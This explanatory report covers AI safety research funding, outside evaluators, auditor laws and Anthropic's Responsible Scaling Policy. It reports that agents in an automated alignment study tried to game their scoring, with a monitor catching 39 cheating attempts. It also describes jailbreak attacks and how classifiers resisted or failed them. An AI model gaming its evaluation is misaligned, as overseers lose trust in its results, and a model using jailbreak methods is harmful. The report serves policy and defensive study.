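½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

times the rate that a 5% share would produce. Doubling the share to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by only about 21%.

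The other numbers come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. Gan assumes that capability research starts with 50% of the computers, safety with 5% and customers with 45%. A regulator wants to reduce the danger without reducing the value of the services customers receive over those 18 months by more than 11.5%.

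| Policy | Share for safety | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% | None |
| Customers give up a constant share | 14.8% | 58% | None |
| Customers give up more at the start | More than a third at first, later 5% | 51% | None |
| Capability research gives up a constant share, and customers cannot use spare computers | 14.3% | 55% | 5 weeks |

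Safety research is more effective when it is done early, because it reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less from early research, because models are weaker and there are fewer computers at that stage.

Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends on whether customers can use the capability research computers after the 18 months, when the company no longer needs them for that research. If customers can use them immediately, they benefit greatly from the research finishing sooner, so the company should take computing power from customers now to avoid a delay. If they can't, a delay harms them little, and capability research should give up the computing power. The better choice switches when customers receive about 63.5% of the computers afterwards.

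Giving up a percentage point of computing power delays research less at a company that already devotes most of its computers to research. Gan finds that when the research share is above 64%, capability research should contribute whatever customers can use. Anthropic's registration statement to the American securities regulator shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covered research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra computing power for safety by slowing capability research. This is plausible but not certain, because the research share might fall below 64% if free users and internal use were excluded.

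The model is better at showing how the answers depend on the assumptions than at predicting risk. Gan says its probabilities follow from the judgements in one scenario and are not estimates. The model includes only one company, and it represents the chance for rivals to take advantage of a slowdown only as a fixed limit on the delay. It also treats safety knowledge as a single quantity that money can buy, so it cannot be used to decide whether the company should study debate or build better sandboxes.

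Gan looked for a constant share of computing power for safety research that a regulator could require before knowing which of 13 assumptions about how that research works was true. In the ten cases where safety work did not also speed up capability research, not knowing added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk. In the other three, where it did, not knowing added up to 5.9 points. Learning from human feedback is one example of work that does both, and a company could use it to meet a required minimum share. Anthropic counted work that served both purposes equally as capability research, but another company could count the same work as safety research and report a higher share without changing what it does.

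### Proposals to push resources towards safety

The AI Futures Project would require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research that outsiders can see. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Either rule would set a minimum for effort but would not require a particular result, so it would be close to a process requirement, and the company would still choose which problems to study.

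The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications, safer automated research, or projects that help society withstand AI's effects. The company could therefore respond to the incentives by serving more customers, without doing extra safety research.

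Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain the proposal but say they aren't sure its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They want to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that a few companies could exploit. For now, they recommend that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, but leave disclosure of general scientific progress voluntary. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is less specific, as it doesn't specify a share of computing power for safety research, according to Gan.

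### When AI systems do the searching

The automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike wanted now exists in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, hallucination, social bias, power seeking, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in data.

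Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method received no credit unless it improved all of them. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

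For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent using the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 also improved an early version of Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten faults. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

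Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, and the researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was probably partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

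In a separate part of the study, thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own. This suggests that once a benchmark exists, an expert's opinion about which method looks promising may add little. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human ideas, because they had read the human literature.

The search was also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processor it used for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. In the earlier incentive model, a firm that doubted enforcement did no research, because the research would have cost $100 million and been worth only $24 million to the firm. If agents could do the same research for $10 million, the firm would go ahead. Cheap search could therefore make requirements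 more effective even when enforcement is weak.

This works only if someone can measure success. The choice of benchmark would matter more than before, because agents would quickly improve whatever it measured. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a law that named a single test might produce little more than good scores on that test. Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor caught 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those 39 the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

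Research on problems without a measurable target could fall further behind. Exploration hacking, the main danger in the debate sketch, has no accepted test. Chen and colleagues also worry about faults too new or rare to have a benchmark, and about behaviour that appears only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Cheap agents might free people to work on these harder problems, but a company under pressure to show progress might instead use the agents to make more of the improvements it can already measure.

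### Checking the companies' accounts

Almost all the evidence about Anthropic's priorities comes from Anthropic. Its account is more credible because it has published unflattering facts, including the faulty training tasks and a safety share of only 6%, but it chose which week to report and how to label the work. Its registration statement is stronger evidence, because American law penalises companies for misleading investors in such documents, but it doesn't list safety spending separately.

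Publication counts can't settle how much of a company's work is safety research. Anthropic keeps much of its capability research secret, so safety probably makes up a much larger share of its publications than of its work. A company could also cut its safety research and still appear to do more of it by publishing less of its other research.

Former employees can describe decisions that companies would rather not discuss. Leike's account is valuable because he led the team whose resources were in question, and reports that OpenAI refused requests for processors support it. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and research leads usually want more computing power than their teams get. A record of what Superalignment requested and received would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

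Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor figures such as how computing power is divided. If they can also examine how the company labels its projects, they could establish whether the 6% figure is as conservative as Anthropic claims.

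## How evaluation bodies and public funders choose their research

Outside evaluators could check figures such as Anthropic's 6%, but only if they have enough access, money and good methods. Access, money and methods also affect what evaluators choose to study. A government institute tends to work on the dangers its ministers name, while the work of a nonprofit or private firm depends more on what AI companies will show it or want to know. All of them favour questions they can answer in the time available.

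### Government institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on national security. The research agenda the institute published in May covers priority risks, better evaluation methods, and ways to keep AI systems aligned and under control, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The risks include cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, manipulation of public opinion and loss of control. The institute's staff break these broad subjects into narrower problems. For example, the autonomous systems team built a benchmark for the abilities a model would need to copy itself. The institute says it concentrates on research that companies and universities can't do or aren't doing.

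It also funds outside researchers. Besides the Alignment Project, it runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The British science ministry's spending plans gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million that Mint lists separately from an annual budget of about £66 million is the total for those four later years. In October 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget, as well as £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain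 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to signal a shift towards innovation and standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the center permanent, said that many of its functions had stayed the same, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

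The center received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan. This difference probably explains why Transformer describes the British institute's funding as almost six times as large, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as about eight times as large.

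The president's budget request for 2027 would raise the center's funding to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, including their vulnerabilities and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would fund publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values". Researchers would find it much harder to agree on a test for American values than to test whether a model will help someone break into a computer.

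Besides its money problems, the center has no permanent director, and Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be softened to suit the AI industry, though others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

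The center still helps develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center developed with the company Scale AI. The answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The roughly 30 models Scale tested got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

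A government's security concern led to DualChem, a new measurement that no law required. It measures how accurately and how readily a model answers. Measuring how much further a novice would get with those answers would still require an uplift study.

### Access to models

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. The British one tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In October the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's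 Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all.

Private evaluators have similar difficulties. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said companies often give only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

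Deadlines like these favour tests that a computer can run and mark. An evaluator can put 600 questions to a model in an afternoon, but recruiting novices and watching them work in a laboratory takes much longer. If evaluators always get only a few days, they have little reason to develop methods that take months.

Companies have recently offered longer engagements, which should help. Under OpenAI's new agreements, assessors can see some of the resources that its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training and publish what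 it finds, but its work is chiefly for OpenAI's researchers. The client's needs therefore influence the research even when the evaluator can report what it likes.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The table compares Accenture with METR and the two government institutes.

| Body | Mandate | Money | Access | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research and testing for the British government | £60 million a year, plus the £120 million promised in October 2026 | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Security risks, evaluation methods, alignment and control |
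| CAISSI | Testing and standards for the American government | $10 million a year from Congress, or about $15 million with the loan | Voluntary agreements with developers | Capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security |
| METR | Independent nonprofit | No payment from AI companies, but free use of some models | Some unreleased models, and some internal resources at OpenAI | What AI agents can do, and whether developers can control them |
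| Accenture | Partnership with Anthropic | A commercial firm that also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses | Similar to an employee's | Evaluation inside Anthropic |

A larger budget seems to produce more findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the American center may have reported flaws privately.

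### METR's time horizon

METR's researchers developed the field's best-known measure of progress without any law requiring it. The time horizon describes how long a task an AI system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

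1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Suppose *h* is one hour and *β* is 1. The model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for an hour, or that it takes an hour to do anything.

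In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used METR's horizons in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when more powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic used them in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) to argue that, if the trend continued, AI systems could by 2027 do tasks that take people weeks. The British institute has also estimated how fast the horizon is growing.

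The measure now has too few long tasks to assess the most capable models reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, just after estimating that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes three of the five longest tasks, and they are a random sample of such work, its true success rate on long tasks could be from about 15% to 95%.

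Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. If METR wanted 50 new 40-hour tasks and had three people try each one, it would need 6,000 hours of skilled work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $600,000 before anyone tested a model. Models may also improve while people are still working on the tasks.

This shows a risk of writing capability thresholds into law. If a law had required stronger safeguards for models with a 40-hour horizon, evaluators would now struggle to tell which models qualified. But the law would also have given developers a reason to pay for longer test tasks. The horizon measures ability, so even a much better version of the measure would not show whether a model was safe.

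### New laws about auditors

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 will require people who conduct certain AI audits to register with the state, and SB 813 lets better-qualified auditors apply for official status as independent verification organisations. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but Newsom ordered officials to implement parts of the laws about a year sooner. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, though a company that has one may reduce its liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

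The audits covered by these laws examine the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can check many of these without predicting how a model will behave, so the laws will probably create more demand for auditors than for new evaluation methods. If a lenient audit reduces liability as much as a thorough one, companies will also have a reason to look for lenient auditors. Illinois will go further and require yearly audits from 2028 under SB 315.

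Newsom also asked four experts how to strengthen California's rules. On 18 November, they recommended that the state require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who weren't sufficiently independent or competent. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed licensed private regulators three years earlier. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

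Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Evaluators are less confident that their methods are ready. Anka Reuel, who had earlier called for technical research to support policy, told NPR that nobody knows how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from a single model to a system of several agents, because more things can affect the result. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, said it was hard to tell at any given time whether the tests were sufficient. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call AI auditing "still immature" in the Singapore agenda.

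Testing an agent may also require different evidence from testing a chatbot. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The evaluator can easily check that the booking is correct, but has to examine every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

Evaluations can still be useful despite these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks are not doing so to pursue a very long-term goal. He also said it was very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the test setting. A law could reasonably require companies to allow such studies and publish the results, but it would be harder to justify treating a good result as proof of safety.

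There may also be too few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Compulsory audits would bring them more money and probably attract new firms, but experienced staff might then spend more time on routine inspections and less on research.

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a company for money or access has a reason to avoid offending it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies "to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Both comments appear in Jefferson Public Radio's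 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it shares an office building with employees of some of those companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships.

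The main proposals deal with different parts of this problem:

| Proposal | What it would change | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments pay into a common fund | No company would pay its own evaluator directly | Companies could still limit access |
| State officials assign auditors | Companies could not shop for a lenient one | Officials would have to judge which auditors are competent |
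| Auditors may not examine their own earlier work, or assign people who recently ran the work under review | Fewer auditors would have a personal interest in the result | Few people have the necessary expertise |
| Evaluators keep control of their reports and disclose conflicts | Readers could judge how far to trust the findings | Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict |
| The law requires audits and specifies their scope | Companies could not refuse an unwelcome evaluator so easily | Companies may do only the minimum |

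Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. This restriction is modest, but a much stricter one may be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise to evaluate AI will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

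Anthropic has endorsed the common fund, and California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Together these measures would remove much of the financial pressure. They would not help an evaluator who had the wrong data or too little time, so evaluators would also need a legal right of access. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff.

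Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries about compulsory audits. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is meant to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements would prevent companies from testing merely for show. Either could be right, depending on whether the law rewards evaluators for finding problems. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators publish their results so that others can judge their work, which would give them a reputation to protect.

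A government evaluator avoids the commercial conflict of interest, which is why Mint recommends the British institute. But a government can also have an interest in the result. The American center lost its ability to publish even though no company was paying it, and Britain's access seems to depend partly on the US government. Having several evaluators with different funders may be safest, since they would be unlikely to have the same reasons to stay silent.

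### Shared lists of priorities

The Singapore Consensus has had two editions, each based on a meeting. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first, in April 2025, and a similar number from 13 countries attended the second, in May 2026. Both meetings included people from universities, AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with existing agendas, including those of the British institute, NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A committee of eight prepared a draft, participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it several times. The 2026 process was similar, with a committee of 14. One of the new members was Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

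This method works well for finding what specialists already agree on. It is less likely to reveal an important problem that all existing agendas neglect, or to preserve a view that only a few participants hold.

The 2025 list had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 list added a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this had been a subsection of the part on control. Bengio and colleagues explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave more attention to models that can detect when they are being tested, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs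 and making sure that people can interrupt it.

Metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, had its own section under risk assessment in 2025 but not in 2026. This seems unfortunate, because evaluators still complain that they can't tell how much their results mean.

The newer list is easier for a funder to use, because it sorts the research by seven policy areas, such as child safety and biological security, and identifies the most urgent work in each. It doesn't rank the areas, so an official with £5 million could find good projects on the list but would still have to decide whether child safety or biological security should come first.

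It is hard to tell whether the list has influenced any funder. People from Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took part in the 2025 meeting in Singapore, and three months later Schmidt Sciences was among the supporters of the Alignment Project. But the British institute that launched the project had also supplied some of the list's priorities, so a grant that matches the list could reflect the institute's own agenda rather than the meeting's influence. Better evidence would be a funder that changed its plans after the meeting and cited the list as a reason.

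## What happened when a company set its own requirements

A shared list of priorities doesn't oblige anyone to act, so its effects are hard to trace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, offers clearer evidence. In the first version, issued in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models without certain safeguards, some of which it didn't yet know how to build. People who worked under the RSP have since described which research it led them to do and where the policy failed.

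The promises had an if-then form. If a model reached a capability threshold, then Anthropic needed a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). These are the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026:

| If a model could… | …then Anthropic needed |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and against theft of the model |
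| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 protection, which Anthropic planned to define later |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could use equally strong temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it had to withdraw or delete the model, and it could not train a comparable one until its security was adequate.

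Most of these were outcome requirements. For example, the ASL-3 rule on misuse required protection that was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, but it did not specify a method or a passing score for the tests.

Anthropic hoped the RSP would be a forcing function, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. It wanted its staff to develop important safeguards faster by treating them as conditions for launching and training models (Anthropic, 2026). It also hoped other companies would adopt similar policies.

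Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of how this worked. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time, where he led the rewriting of its policy. He therefore knows the subject well, but he has a reason to present the rewrite favourably. He expected the forcing function to work because companies would try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly associated with safety, and in his view it never depended on an unbreakable promise.

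### Classifiers against misuse

To meet the ASL-3 rule on misuse, Anthropic had to deal with jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised so that a model answers when it should refuse. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reproduces an October 2024 plan with four layers of defence: controls on access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

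*Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, describes the method Anthropic's researchers used for the second layer. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model then wrote many examples of each kind, translated them, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers used these examples to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, and can stop it before it is finished. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

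The researchers first invited people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype was expensive to run and refused many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak attempts generated by computer:

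| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

A public trial in February 2025 went less well. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The practical version was evidently easier to break than the prototype, although more people were trying.

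Anthropic published an improved version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Attackers had learned to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer. The new classifier therefore reads the request and the answer together. Because this takes more computing power, a lighter check screens every conversation first and passes on only the suspicious ones. The combination used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the new classifier on every conversation. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

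The check that needs less compute uses linear probes, the same simple tool that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tested. Researchers had used probes to study neural networks for years before anyone wrote an ASL-3 rule. So the requirement gave researchers a problem and a reason to solve it, but part of the solution came from discovery-led research.

It is harder to tell how much of this work Anthropic would have done anyway. The company credits the rule for the classifiers. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized them largely because of the RSP, and that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. Both are describing their own success, but their claim is plausible because a filter that blocks some paying customers and adds almost a quarter to computing costs is not an obvious commercial investment. Companies had already used content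 filters, so the rule seems to have greatly improved a known approach rather than produced a new one.

Much of the policy's effect was on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers to exempt, and partners that host the models had to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the public goal helped them work together. A published report on the ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect. When someone proposed a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

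Karnofsky is nevertheless unsure that the result was worth the effort. Anthropic made its models very resistant to jailbreaks on a few subjects, and it might have reduced risk more by making them somewhat resistant on many.

### Disagreement about security

The ASL-3 security rule required Anthropic to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. The rule covered most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff working on security or related tasks to comply.

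Karnofsky says the rule led Anthropic to hire more security staff sooner, which he thinks is good. He is less sure about the emphasis on weights, particularly on limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Such limits work because the weights are so large. If they took up one terabyte, a thief restricted to one megabyte per second would need more than 11 days to copy them, and staff might notice in time. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that they distracted Anthropic from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. About six weeks after he published this criticism, Anthropic began its company-wide security effort.

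Staff also disagreed about what the rule meant. Some thought it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with permission to use the weights be unable to steal them. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the looser one without limiting the flow of data.

Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and defined them as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, so the rule no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal them. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It took effect on 14 May, the same month the company declared its ASL-3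 protections active. The easier interpretation may have been the sensible one, but a regulator would probably not have let a developer adopt it just before having to comply.

### Targets that seemed out of reach

In 2023, Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't predict what much more capable models would require, but it promised to define the next level's conditions by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4 by releasing Claude 4 Opus. A marked-up copy of the policy showed the changed wording, but the web page listing the revisions did not highlight it.

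Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting the weights from states, and perhaps making models equally resistant to jailbreaks by states. RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for model weights in 2024, which show how demanding this would be:

| RAND level | Attackers that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
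| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He says the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

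The prospect of a pause also affected risk assessment. Anthropic's own policy would have required it to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

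A decision in February 2026 shows how much the policy left to judgement. Two weeks before replacing the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this ability was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold for this ability would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. At higher thresholds, where a decision could have had far greater consequences for the company, the same people would have had to make equally uncertain judgements.

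Karnofsky concludes that a good target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning it would still look like a good use of effort after circumstances change. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable, whereas ASL-3 security was either too easy or too hard, depending on the interpretation. He had originally based the targets on what would make the risk low, partly because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do.

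Whether a company can meet a target, however, depends on how long it is willing to wait. In May 2025 Anthropic believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". In February 2026 it wrote that the strongest of these might be impossible without collective action. Karnofsky accepts that a long pause might have made some of them possible. But he thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake, because rivals would continue and governments would probably dismiss the warning.

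### Version 3.0 and its roadmap

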